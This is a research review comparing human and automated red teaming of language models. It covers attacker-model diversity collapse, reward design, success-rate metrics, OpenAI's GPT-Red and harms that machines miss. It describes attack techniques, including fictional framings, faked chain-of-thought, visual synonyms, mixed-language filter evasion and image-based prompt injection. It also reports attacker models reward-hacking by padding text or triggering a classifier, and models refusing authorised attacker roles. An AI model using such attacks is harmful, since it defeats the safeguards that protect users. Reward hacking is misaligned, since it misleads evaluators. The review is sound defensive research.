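Attacker models can lose variety when they are trained only to succeed. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model and a defender against each other three times, rewarding the attacker for success alone. He measured variety with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. By the end, attacks with the same goal were only 61% to 63% as spread out as before training. Meanwhile, the success rate of first attempts against the original defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points, so anyone tracking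 only that rate would have seen steady improvement.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, investigated why attacker models lose variety. An attacker facing a fixed defender lost half its variety after 12 updates, while one facing a defender that kept learning lost only 11%. After 24 updates the two were almost level, with 52% and 55% of their original variety left. In this experiment, training the defender delayed the loss but did not prevent it, though each condition was run only once and the defender's updates were small.

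The second experiment also shows that a tactic can become dominant with only a small advantage. Late in training, a single four-word opening appeared in 83% to 88% of the attacks on the learning defender. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The attacker model had largely stopped using approaches that still worked about half the time. Tava's results are consistent with a success-only reward repeatedly amplifying small differences, but he did not test this by changing the reward. Nobody checked the scorer's decisions by hand, so the differences might even come from bias in the scorer.

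Tava's training method also makes rare failures harder to find. The attacker model writes 16 attacks for each goal, and training compares each attack with the group's average. If all 16 fail, the attacker model learns nothing from that group. A tactic that works 1% of the time would fail in all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, even if the attacker model used it for the whole group. A single success gives the tactic a large boost, but the attacker model has to keep trying the tactic long enough to get one.

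Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker model collapsed to a few framings, mostly presenting harmful requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. The defender they trained against their stronger attacker gave harmful replies to 4.7% of prompts from a standard test set, but to 24% of prompts from a collection of jailbreaks that had circulated online. They suggest that the defender may be weaker against these jailbreaks because it saw a narrow range of attacks in training.

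### Rewarding variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, which raised the average distance between attacks only from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. The bonus rewarded variety in wording, so the attacker model replaced some of its novels with documentaries and training courses but still hid the request inside a fictional or professional task. In the two-tactic example, the bonus applies directly to tactics, but a real attacker model chooses words, which it can vary a great deal while using the same tactic.

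Beutel and colleagues had already tried to reward variety more directly at OpenAI in 2024. Their attacker model made several attempts at each goal, and its reward was

*R* = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × length factor

with the similarity term applying only to the first attempt and the difference term only to later ones. Multiplying the terms stops the attacker model from giving up on one of them. For example, compare a repeated attack that scores 1 for success and 0.05 for difference with a new one that scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores would favour the repeat, by 1.05 to 1, but multiplying them favours the new attack, by 0.25 to 0.05. The researchers included the length factor because attacker models could look more original by adding arbitrary text, which is reward hacking again.

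They also tried to separate style from subject. Requests for help with fraud and burglary have different embeddings, even if both are phrased as satirical articles. The researchers therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and measured how much the remaining parts differed. The table gives their main results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Attacker model | Attempts that succeeded | Variety of style (higher is more varied) |
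|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no further training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with an earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Trained with the full reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The full reward recovered much of the variety but moderately lowered the success rate. Two details make this result less impressive. First, attacks produced by the earlier novelty reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher variety scores, so people need to check these scores by reading the attacks. Second, the success rates come from a general classifier for unsafe content. When the researchers instead measured whether each attack achieved its assigned goal, their multi-attempt method succeeded only 3% of the time, because the attacker model had mostly learned to trigger the general classifier without pursuing the goal.

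Later work supports diversity rewards, with some reservations. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In the main comparison, this reward made the attacker model slightly worse on the kinds of task it had trained on but better on unfamiliar ones, which is the right trade-off for finding new failures. With some settings, however, the reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

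OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red against many defenders. In its early experiments, attacker models trained against a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, and including many defenders reduced the problem. Suppose tactic A works 60% of the time on one defender and 10% on another, while tactic B works 40% and 50% of the time. Across the two defenders, an attacker model that always uses A succeeds 35% of the time on average, and one that always uses B succeeds 45% of the time. A model that first identifies the defender can use the better tactic on each and succeed 55% of the time. Training against both defenders therefore rewards the model for keeping both tactics and probing before it attacks.

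OpenAI tested whether an attacker model tailors its attacks by training one against nine defenders, then trying the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. But training against several defenders works only to the extent that they differ. If they all share a weakness, the attacker can end up using only attacks that exploit it. Training also does little to preserve a tactic that all of them resist, even if it would work on the next model. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its own past models, which may well have a lot in common.

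Human examples can push an attacker model towards approaches it would not have found by itself. Beutel and colleagues built their jailbreak goals from a public dataset of attempts by human red teamers, and rewarded the attacker model for staying close to an example at the start of each series. That reward contributed more to variety than the goal-specific scoring did. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red is easy to steer with a few examples or some general advice about strategy, but it bases this on reading the model's attacks, not on a measured comparison. Examples are probably the easiest remedy here, since an attacker model can turn one person's odd discovery into thousands of variants, although someone still has to make that discovery first.

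### Attacker models that refuse

Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look like one. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. *ATTCK-R* (2026) found that most of the instruction-trained models it tried refused to act as the attacker, and it ended up using only Qwen-3 models.

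When an attacker model refuses to attack, it is easy to mistake the result for evidence that the target is safe. In some of the *ATTCK-R* tests, the attacker model and the target exchanged many messages without the attacker making a serious attempt. Suppose an attacker model works through 100 scenarios, refuses in 30 and succeeds in 35 of the remaining 70. Reporting a 35% success rate would be misleading, because the attacker succeeded in half the scenarios it attempted and the other 30 went untested. Those 30 would probably involve the most sensitive subjects, because safety training is strictest there.

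Technical failures can also be mistaken for refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) asked four models to break into a vulnerable computer system and described the task as authorised security testing. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet had refused 42% of the time. When the researchers checked, all 91 "refusals" were capacity failures at the model's provider, and they found no real refusals in 400 runs. How often a model refuses depends on the task and how the operator describes it, so red teamers should count refusals separately and report how they identified them.

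The model family also affects how often an attacker model refuses to attack. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model played both attacker and defender. A version of Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to attack, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacking role, while Qwen models refused less than 0.11% of the time.

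The usual way to keep an attacker model from refusing is to start from a model without safety training, as Beutel and colleagues did. Reinforcement learning can also overcome refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues began with a reasoning model that succeeded on none of the goals in one test set, partly because it recognised the task as adversarial and censored itself. After they rewarded it both for succeeding and for committing to the attack in its private reasoning, its success rate rose to 79%.

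Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it a good attacker. In the same tests, an ordinary Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded on 23.3% of goals with a single message. A version whose refusals researchers had removed succeeded on 22.5%, and a version trained to attack succeeded on 79.1%. An organisation that tests a product with a downloaded "uncensored" model could therefore be reassured by a low success rate that is mostly due to a weak attacker. Good attacker models are also dangerous to share, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outside testers may have to choose between a capable model that refuses to attack and a compliant one that attacks badly.

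### Shared blind spots

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used it to attack other models in the GPT-5 series. An attacker model from the same family as its target might miss failures that both models have trouble recognising. For example, if neither has learned that a phrase is an insult in some regional dialect, the attacker may never try it, and a scorer from the same family may not flag it when the target uses it.

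No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis directly. An attacker from the same model family as its target could even have an advantage, since it may be good at imitating reasoning similar to its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen attacker against GPT-4.1 and then used it on models from Microsoft, Meta and Google. With several messages per attack, it succeeded on between 82% and 93% of goals. Its attacks evidently worked across families, but a success rate can't show which failures it never looked for.

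To test directly whether attacker models overlook failures in targets from their own family, researchers could run attackers from several families against one target, with the same goals and number of queries. People would then sort the successful attacks into failure types without knowing which model wrote them. If the attacker from the target's family kept missing types that the others found, developers would have a good reason to use their competitors' models as attackers.

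## Success rates of people and machines on the same tasks

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly given human red teamers and automated attackers the same goals and counted their successes. People did far better than the automated attackers in the earliest of these comparisons, but far worse in a prominent one from 2026. Attacker models improved a great deal in that time, but the studies also counted different things, which can make the same attacker look weak or strong.

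### Success per attempt and success per scenario

The gap between success per attempt and success per scenario widens with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of breaking a scenario within 50 attempts and about a 98% chance within 200. Two equally good attackers could therefore appear to differ by a factor of thirty if one study reported success per attempt and the other success per scenario after 50 attempts.

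Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of a new open-weight model, which anyone can download. Gray Swan attacked the model with an automated attacker called Shade, which had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. In cybersecurity, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, few attempts succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

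The formula is only a rough guide, because some scenarios are much harder than others. If attacks succeed on 4% of attempts in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in only about 44% of them.

Something similar happened in a public contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts succeeded. Spread evenly over 37 scenarios, that is about 324 attempts each, and the formula predicts that people would break about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35%. Researchers therefore have to measure success per scenario directly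 instead of calculating it from success per attempt.

### Scripts and typing by hand

Crucible is a free website, run by the security company Dreadnode, where people practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, the user tries to extract a secret string from a model. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made at 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded. When all of a user's attempts at one challenge are counted as a single case, the success rate was 69.5% for cases in which the user used automation and 47.6% for those in which the user worked entirely by hand.

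"Automated" often meant only that the user had written a script, which might send hundreds of variations on a request without involving an attacker model. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the purely automated ones 76.9%. A person had set up the attack even in the purely automated cases, so the study is mostly evidence about people with better tools. It doesn't show what would happen if a company replaced its red teamers.

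Scripts and people sometimes succeeded in different ways. One challenge used a chatbot connected to a database of films and snacks, with one table off limits. A user's script first got the chatbot to reveal the table's contents on its 614th attempt. Most people typing by hand would have given up long before that. On another challenge, a user got the secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as part of a guessing game.

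Users chose their own method, which is the biggest problem with the comparison. People who can write a script may know more about attacking models, or may be more determined, which would make automation look better than it is. Users also tended to automate the harder challenges, which would have the opposite effect. Comparing users on the same challenge removes the effect of difficulty, and automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But some of those rates are based on only one or two automated successes, and the comparison still doesn't account for skill.

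Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using automation. They counted sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models to help sort the rest. Someone who gave up after three tries therefore counts as a manual failure, although three tries are a poor test of manual ability. Automated sessions also had more chances to succeed, with a reported average of 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. The higher figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset.

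People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated successes. The difference is partly a selection effect, since people don't usually write a script for a challenge they have already solved.

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. *Beyond Automation* (2026) used it in a related field, penetration testing, in which testers break into a computer network with its owner's permission. The researchers matched 40 people in pairs and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding assistant. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. The researchers also tested an autonomous agent, which never gained a foothold on any internal machine. The study's design would carry over to red teaming, but the agent's result may not, since breaking into a network takes different skills from misleading a language model.

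### Crowds and individuals

In 2024, people still had a large lead over automated attacks. A study from that year compared human red teamers, who could talk to a model over several turns, with automated attacks that sent a single message. The figures here come from reviewers' comments on the study, reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). The tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on models with added defences. Against a defence called representation rerouting, the success rate was 51.7% for people and 8.3% for all the automated attacks combined. The rates were 75.4% and 10.0% against a second defence, and 87.9% and 68.3% against a third.

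Some of this lead probably came from the extra turns, which machines can also use. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker model, for example, later did well with several messages per attack. Automated attacks also improved. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model against Circuit Breakers, a defence based on representation rerouting, and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench.

The same paper found that people still had an advantage on prompt injections, but mainly as a group. More than 500 people competed to hijack assistants in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, and the paper's evolutionary search attempted some of the same scenarios. Each scenario combined a task with a particular model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the search broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries for each.

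The 100% is the combined result for the whole crowd. If ten people each have a 30% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will succeed about 97% of the time. The search had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run. If three independent runs each had a 69% chance, at least one would also succeed about 97% of the time, though in practice all three might fail on some scenarios. Nasr and colleagues thought repeated runs would probably help the search considerably.

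Individuals did less well than the crowd. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, the search broke 69%, and the other two participants broke fewer. The gap between the best participant and the search is only about two scenarios. Participants put much more effort into some scenarios than others, so the best participant might have done better with an equal number of attempts at each.

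A company that wants to know whether its product will withstand attacks after release should look at the crowd's result, because the product will face everyone who tries to break it. The individuals' results are more useful for deciding whether a program could do the work of one red teamer on a team of five.

Between 0% and 43.7% of people's submissions succeeded, depending on the model and defence, but the contest's rules make these rates hard to interpret. The top prize was $8,000, but whoever found the shortest successful attack on a challenge also won $200, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. To score, an attack also had to leave the assistant able to finish its user's task. The search didn't have to meet this requirement, and the researchers ignored it in their main results.

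Some researchers pool human and automated attacks instead of comparing them. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that shows untrusted text to the model as an image. They spent about $20,000 on 144 hours of work by seven experts, and also ran two automated attackers. Their main results pool every attack that the experts or the automated attackers found. With the defence in place, the pooled attacks succeeded on 31.0% of the AgentDojo tests against GPT-5.4 mini. Pooling is the right way to test a defence, since a real attacker could use either method, but readers can't tell from the pooled figure whether people or machines contributed more.

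### What the 13% measures

In a July 2026 announcement, OpenAI said that its attacker model, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The company rebuilt the scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. In the accompanying paper, OpenAI describes the comparison in terms of average attack success rate. The company doesn't explain in either document how it calculated the human figure.

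The 13% figure is unlikely to be the share of human attempts that succeeded, because the highest such rate against any model in the contest was 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, because that share was higher for every model in the contest, even Claude Opus 4.5, at 35%.

More likely, OpenAI measured how often individual attacks that people had submitted worked on GPT-5.1. It describes the dataset as a collection of environments with human-written attacks, and it removed those attacks so that a machine could write new ones. Contest participants could try an attack and see the reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Across all 13 models, 8,648 of 67,634 judged submissions (12.8%) succeeded. The rate for GPT-5.1 alone could be quite different, but 13% is plausible for submitted attacks.

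If this reading is right, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with a typical human attack, and the best human attack in each scenario would have done better. Judging by the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the crowd as a whole probably broke at least 35% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red would still be well ahead if the crowd's true rate was close to 35%, but that rate could have been much higher.

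Both sides could learn from failed attacks. People in the contest saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and saw how the model replied. On average they made about four attempts for every one they submitted, but they had no automatic judge until they submitted. GPT-Red could also test its drafts, and its testing tool can add feedback from model judges and the probability of each token in the target's output.

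Access to the target accounts for part of GPT-Red's lead. OpenAI also gave the scenarios to an ordinary prompted GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it on GPT-5.1, it roughly matched people, who could test theirs. It did significantly better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries, so its training evidently helped too.

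People may also have tried less hard against GPT-5.1 than against other models. They shared a prize pool of $40,000 and could switch freely between models, whose names the organisers had disguised. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the second of the two main rounds, and it apparently received fewer attempts than any other model. In most scenarios, an attack also had to make the model both take the harmful action and hide what had happened from the user, with another model judging whether the final reply was convincing.

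OpenAI cautions in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red teamers.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

The percentages in the table look contradictory until one compares who or what each of them describes.

| Test | Human side | Automated side | People | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, three defences, 2024 | Red teamers with several turns | Single-message attacks, combined | 51.7% to 87.9% | 8.3% to 68.3% |
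| Crucible, 2024–25 | Users working only by hand | Users with scripts, many of whom also worked by hand | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| 29 AgentDojo scenarios, 2025 | Everyone who tried, as a group | One run of a search | 100% | 69% |
| The same 29 scenarios | Best of three individuals | One run of a search | 75% | 69% |
| Contest scenarios on GPT-5.1, 2026 | Probably a typical submitted attack | GPT-Red, after testing drafts | 13% | 84% |

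Pooling explains much of the difference between the two AgentDojo results and the GPT-5.1 result. A crowd can break every scenario even though most of its submissions fail, so the same people could succeed on 100% of scenarios but only 13% of submissions.

Differences in skill make averages especially misleading. In the contest that supplied OpenAI's scenarios, the 50 most active users produced about 88% of all activity. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The contest's average would be a poor guide to the results a company would get by hiring that person.

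The automated attackers also differed, since Nasr and colleagues' search relied on an ordinary language model while GPT-Red had trained against other models in the GPT-5 series. People in Gray Swan's contest didn't know which model they were attacking. These differences make the 2025 result weak evidence that people would beat GPT-Red today, and the 2026 result weak evidence that the earlier search was better than people.

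It's hard to set equal budgets for people and machines. A machine can make hundreds of attempts while a person reads one reply, so limiting both to the same number of attempts would remove the machine's main advantage. Giving both the same number of hours would heavily favour the machine, but that might be fair if a company mostly cares about meeting a release date. Cost is probably the most useful basis. The experts in *Render Before Reading* cost roughly $140 an hour, and researchers could spend the same amount on computing time for an attacker model. They would have to decide how much of the attacker's training cost to include, which depends on how many products it will test.

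People and machines may not receive the same task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* compares instructions from earlier exercises and finds that those for people tend to be longer, more specific to a subject, and more reliant on participants' expertise. Instructions for attacker models more often describe harm in general terms. People also usually work through a chat window, while attacker models connect to the target directly and can run more complicated attacks. A study that compared their success rates without adjusting for these differences would partly be measuring the effects of the instructions and software.

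A better study would give individuals, teams and attacker models the same scenarios, instructions and feedback. It would assign people to scenarios at random and report the share of scenarios each group broke at several levels of spending. For example, if an attacker model broke more scenarios than individuals at $100 but fewer than a team at $10,000, a company could use the model for routine checks and still pay for a team before a major release.

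### Old human attacks on a newer model

OpenAI replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6 without success. GPT-5.6 had been trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, so this result suggests that training on a machine's attacks can protect a model against attacks that people wrote independently. This may be partly because people and GPT-Red used some of the same tactics. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful human tactic was imitating the model's private reasoning, which GPT-Red had also learned to do. On one of OpenAI's tests of this tactic, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

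But a replay can only test attacks that people have already written. Someone attacking GPT-5.6 in person would see an attack fail, read the reply and try something else. Nasr and colleagues' results show that testing only with old attacks can make a weak defence look excellent. Against two defences that try to keep a model focused on its user's request, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their search, which adapted its attacks, succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search.

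Some old attacks would fail even if the model hadn't improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many didn't work a second time. Attacks on weak models also transferred poorly to strong ones. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks, only 109 of them against GPT-5.1. If OpenAI replayed this collection, people had aimed most of the attacks at other models, many of them weaker.

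OpenAI also had GPT-Red write new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios. This is a harder test than the replay because GPT-Red can adapt, but its attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. However, GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks, datasets and a whole area of work (coding agents) left out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. The model can evidently still fail when an attack or a situation is new to it, and people might find such attacks too.

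The obvious next test is to let people attack GPT-5.6 directly, with prizes and time to adapt. According to Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its contest several times in 2026, most recently in August. If GPT-5.6 was a target, the share of scenarios in which people succeeded would be much better evidence than the replay.

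## Kinds of failure that people find and machines miss

Red teamers need to achieve the goals they are set and also notice problems nobody had thought of, but a success rate measures only how often they do the first. Suppose a pupil gets a homework chatbot to write a whole essay by asking for one sentence at a time. She has found a *new route* to a harm the company already knew about. Another pupil notices that the chatbot gives simpler explanations to children with foreign names. If nobody at the company had considered this, he has found a *new harm*. An attacker model trained to extract essays would be rewarded for the first discovery but not the second.

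People clearly find new harms, but it's less clear that machines can't, because developers usually give them fixed goals. When people find a failure that a machine missed, the machine may have been incapable of finding it, or the failure may have been outside the goals its developers set.

### Imitated voices and visual synonyms

Ahmad and colleagues count GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices as a newly discovered risk. The model did this without being tricked into it. An attacker model that exchanged only text with GPT-4o would have missed the imitation, since a transcript doesn't show what a voice sounds like. That would be a limitation of the set-up, because software can compare two voices. A developer who had already thought of the problem could have told an attacker model to listen for changes in voice.

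OpenAI often gives people open-ended instructions when it wants them to look for new risks. An attacker model that can process sound could get the same instructions, and it might well report a copied voice as strange. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Red teamers also found that *visual synonyms* could get sexually explicit pictures out of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. A visual synonym is an innocent description of something that looks like a forbidden thing, as spilled red paint can look like blood. OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing the system. The harm was already on the company's list, but the route to it was new, and finding it depended on knowing how a picture would look to other people. A language model that never saw the pictures would have struggled to find it. An attacker model that can look at each picture and revise its request could probably find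 visual synonyms by trial and error, so this is a weak example of a failure that only people can find.

### Local customs, languages and professions

Cultural harms are a better candidate for failures that people find and machines miss. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India to collect 26,139 AI-generated pictures that 524 participants considered harmful. The organisers encouraged prompts that looked innocent. In Karnataka, a participant asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands instead of touching the elder's feet. In Nigeria, some participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. In Ghana, a prompt for an "Ewe surgeon", meaning a surgeon from the Ewe ethnic group, produced a white man operating on a sheep.

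The submission form listed standard categories of harm, such as stereotypes and sexual content, but participants could also choose "other" and explain. They reported many of the unfamiliar harms this way. A scorer built around the standard categories would have missed the handshake picture, and the developer would never have had the chance to decide whether it was a safety problem. Some readers will doubt that it is, and people in Karnataka may disagree about it too.

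The study doesn't show that a machine would have missed these harms, because it included no attacker model. Rastogi and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier online contest, whose participants came mostly from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both the study and the contest. More of the contest's prompts mentioned culturally specific things (74%, compared with 58% of the students' prompts), but those references leaned towards art, while the students wrote more about food, rituals and social life. So the difference depended at least partly on whom the organisers asked. A language model could explain that some Indian children touch their elders' feet, but somebody would have to ask it to check pictures for mistakes of that kind.

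The students often mixed languages within a prompt, which might get past safety filters trained mainly on English. Rastogi and colleagues tested two filters on the mixed prompts and on English translations of them, and both filters flagged only slightly fewer of the mixed prompts. ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the translations, and the second filter flagged 20.6% and 20.9%. About 39% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English got through in their original form, but it flagged other prompts only before translation. Much of the apparent evasion may therefore be noise or the result of poor translation.

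The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Singapore's government tested models across nine countries and ten languages. Red teamers succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. But *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes an automated system that can also attack models in several languages, over several turns.

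It is harder to give an attacker model local knowledge than vocabulary. One of the 22 researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argued that "multilingual" doesn't mean "multicultural". Human red teams can also lack this knowledge, since none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models.

*Anecdoctoring* (2025) gives an attacker model some local knowledge by generating attacks from real fact checks, so the prompts reflect false stories that have circulated in particular places. The paper notes that professional translators can struggle to imitate real disinformation because this takes psychological and social media skills as well as language skills. The method reaches harms that a generic attacker model would probably overlook, but it depends on local fact-checkers having already noticed the stories.

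Automated red teaming can also miss mistakes that take professional knowledge to recognize. OpenAI had scientists assess its o1 models' ability to write protocols for biological experiments and their knowledge of laboratory safety. A protocol that omits a safety step may look fine to anyone who has never worked in a laboratory. A developer could ask a capable attacker model to look for omissions, and it might find the missing step. But if the scorer makes the same mistake as the target, only someone with independent knowledge would catch it.

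### Long conversations and images

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* both reported that it was weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and had limited reach with images. OpenAI said human testers would keep covering both gaps.

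OpenAI's paper, however, describes training GPT-Red on both multi-turn conversations and images. In some jailbreak scenarios, it could steer a conversation over several turns before making the harmful request. In image scenarios, it could use an image generator and revise a picture's layout and wording before submitting it. One picture was a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included an address for stolen data.

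The press reports are consistent with the paper, because OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on conversations and images than on other attacks. The paper reports that GPT-Red had some success in every setting, but its main results don't include separate success rates for conversations or images, so it's hard to know how weak GPT-Red is in those two areas.

Automated attackers may not remain weak at multi-turn conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that people did much better than automated attacks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker model has since done well over several turns.

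These results only concern new routes to forbidden answers, but a long conversation can also go wrong when nobody is attacking. For example, a chatbot might gradually start agreeing with everything a lonely user believes, without giving a forbidden answer. A person might notice the change while testing something else. A scorer that checks only for forbidden answers would miss it, however many turns the attacker model had.

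### An attack that surprised GPT-Red's makers

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that its makers hadn't seen before, in which it imitated its targets' private reasoning. OpenAI calls this a *fake chain of thought*. Speaking to reporters, one of the researchers compared it to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they had already checked the sum.

GPT-Red's attack was both new and highly effective, a combination that OpenAI found lacking in automated red teamers in 2024. This is good evidence that attacker models can do more than reuse what people have taught them.

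OpenAI's paper acknowledges that other researchers discovered GPT-Red's attack at about the same time, and people also used the tactic in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. The discovery therefore doesn't show that a machine can find attacks that people can't. The attack was also only a new and better way to cause harms that OpenAI had already specified, such as leaking private data.

### Faults in the organisation

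Some failures come from the organisation that builds or tests the model. In *Organization Matters*, a worker at a social media company described a team of four in which each member monitored a different set of keywords. The team discussed only those keywords and had no broader goal, so nobody was responsible for noticing harmful comments that contained none of them.

Another interviewee, who worked for an outside red-teaming firm, described fabricating reports of weather disasters. The leadership first thought the material might help promote the product, then angrily ordered the team to stop attacking. "They want the blue team to win," the interviewee said.

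An attacker model that sees only the target's replies can't discover that managers have stopped a test. A company could give a model its emails and meeting notes and ask it to look for such problems, but managers who stop a test because they dislike the results seem unlikely to ask for that search. A stopped test is therefore probably the best candidate for a failure that only people will find. But the red teamers described the problem to outside researchers in an interview, and there's no sign that the company's process recorded it.

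A model's documentation can also be at fault. In August 2024, 495 hackers at DEF CON tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), participants won money by showing that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. A machine could do some of this work if it were given the documentation and told to look for contradictions. Rewarding an attacker model only for harmful replies would not train it to check the documentation.

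### How instructions steer the search

If machines miss some harms because nobody tells them to look for those harms, the wording of their instructions matters a lot. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Some instructions told red teamers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into detailed categories.

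The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises, all written for people, and had a language model rewrite them to focus on threats to autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. Each version described the risk at one of three levels of detail. An attacker model followed the instructions, and the researchers sent the resulting attacks to five target models, which gave them 20,812 usable results. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

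| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, narrower or very specific risk | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Some differences by specificity are larger than the average suggests. Against GLM-5.2, the best-defended of the five targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only about 5% succeeded when they named a narrower kind. The researchers think that naming a severe harm triggered refusals. A company that tests only the most alarming requests could therefore overestimate its model's safety.

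The researchers also found that a typical change in the named risk multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, while a typical change in the target model multiplied them by 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeeded at first, these changes would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of risk mattered nearly as much as the choice of target, but neither effect was huge.

The results on the risk and its level of detail are stronger because the researchers deliberately varied both. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other features of those instructions might explain their effects. The attackers were also all models, so the results may not apply to people, who might get bored with their instructions and sometimes find new harms by straying from them.

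The researchers conclude that an exercise's coverage is "largely a design decision". This is sensible, but it goes somewhat beyond their experiment, which measured how often attacks succeeded and didn't count harms outside the named areas. The way exercises work supports the conclusion more directly. If nobody tells an attacker model to look for a harm, and the scorer doesn't recognise it, finding no examples is very weak evidence that the target is safe.

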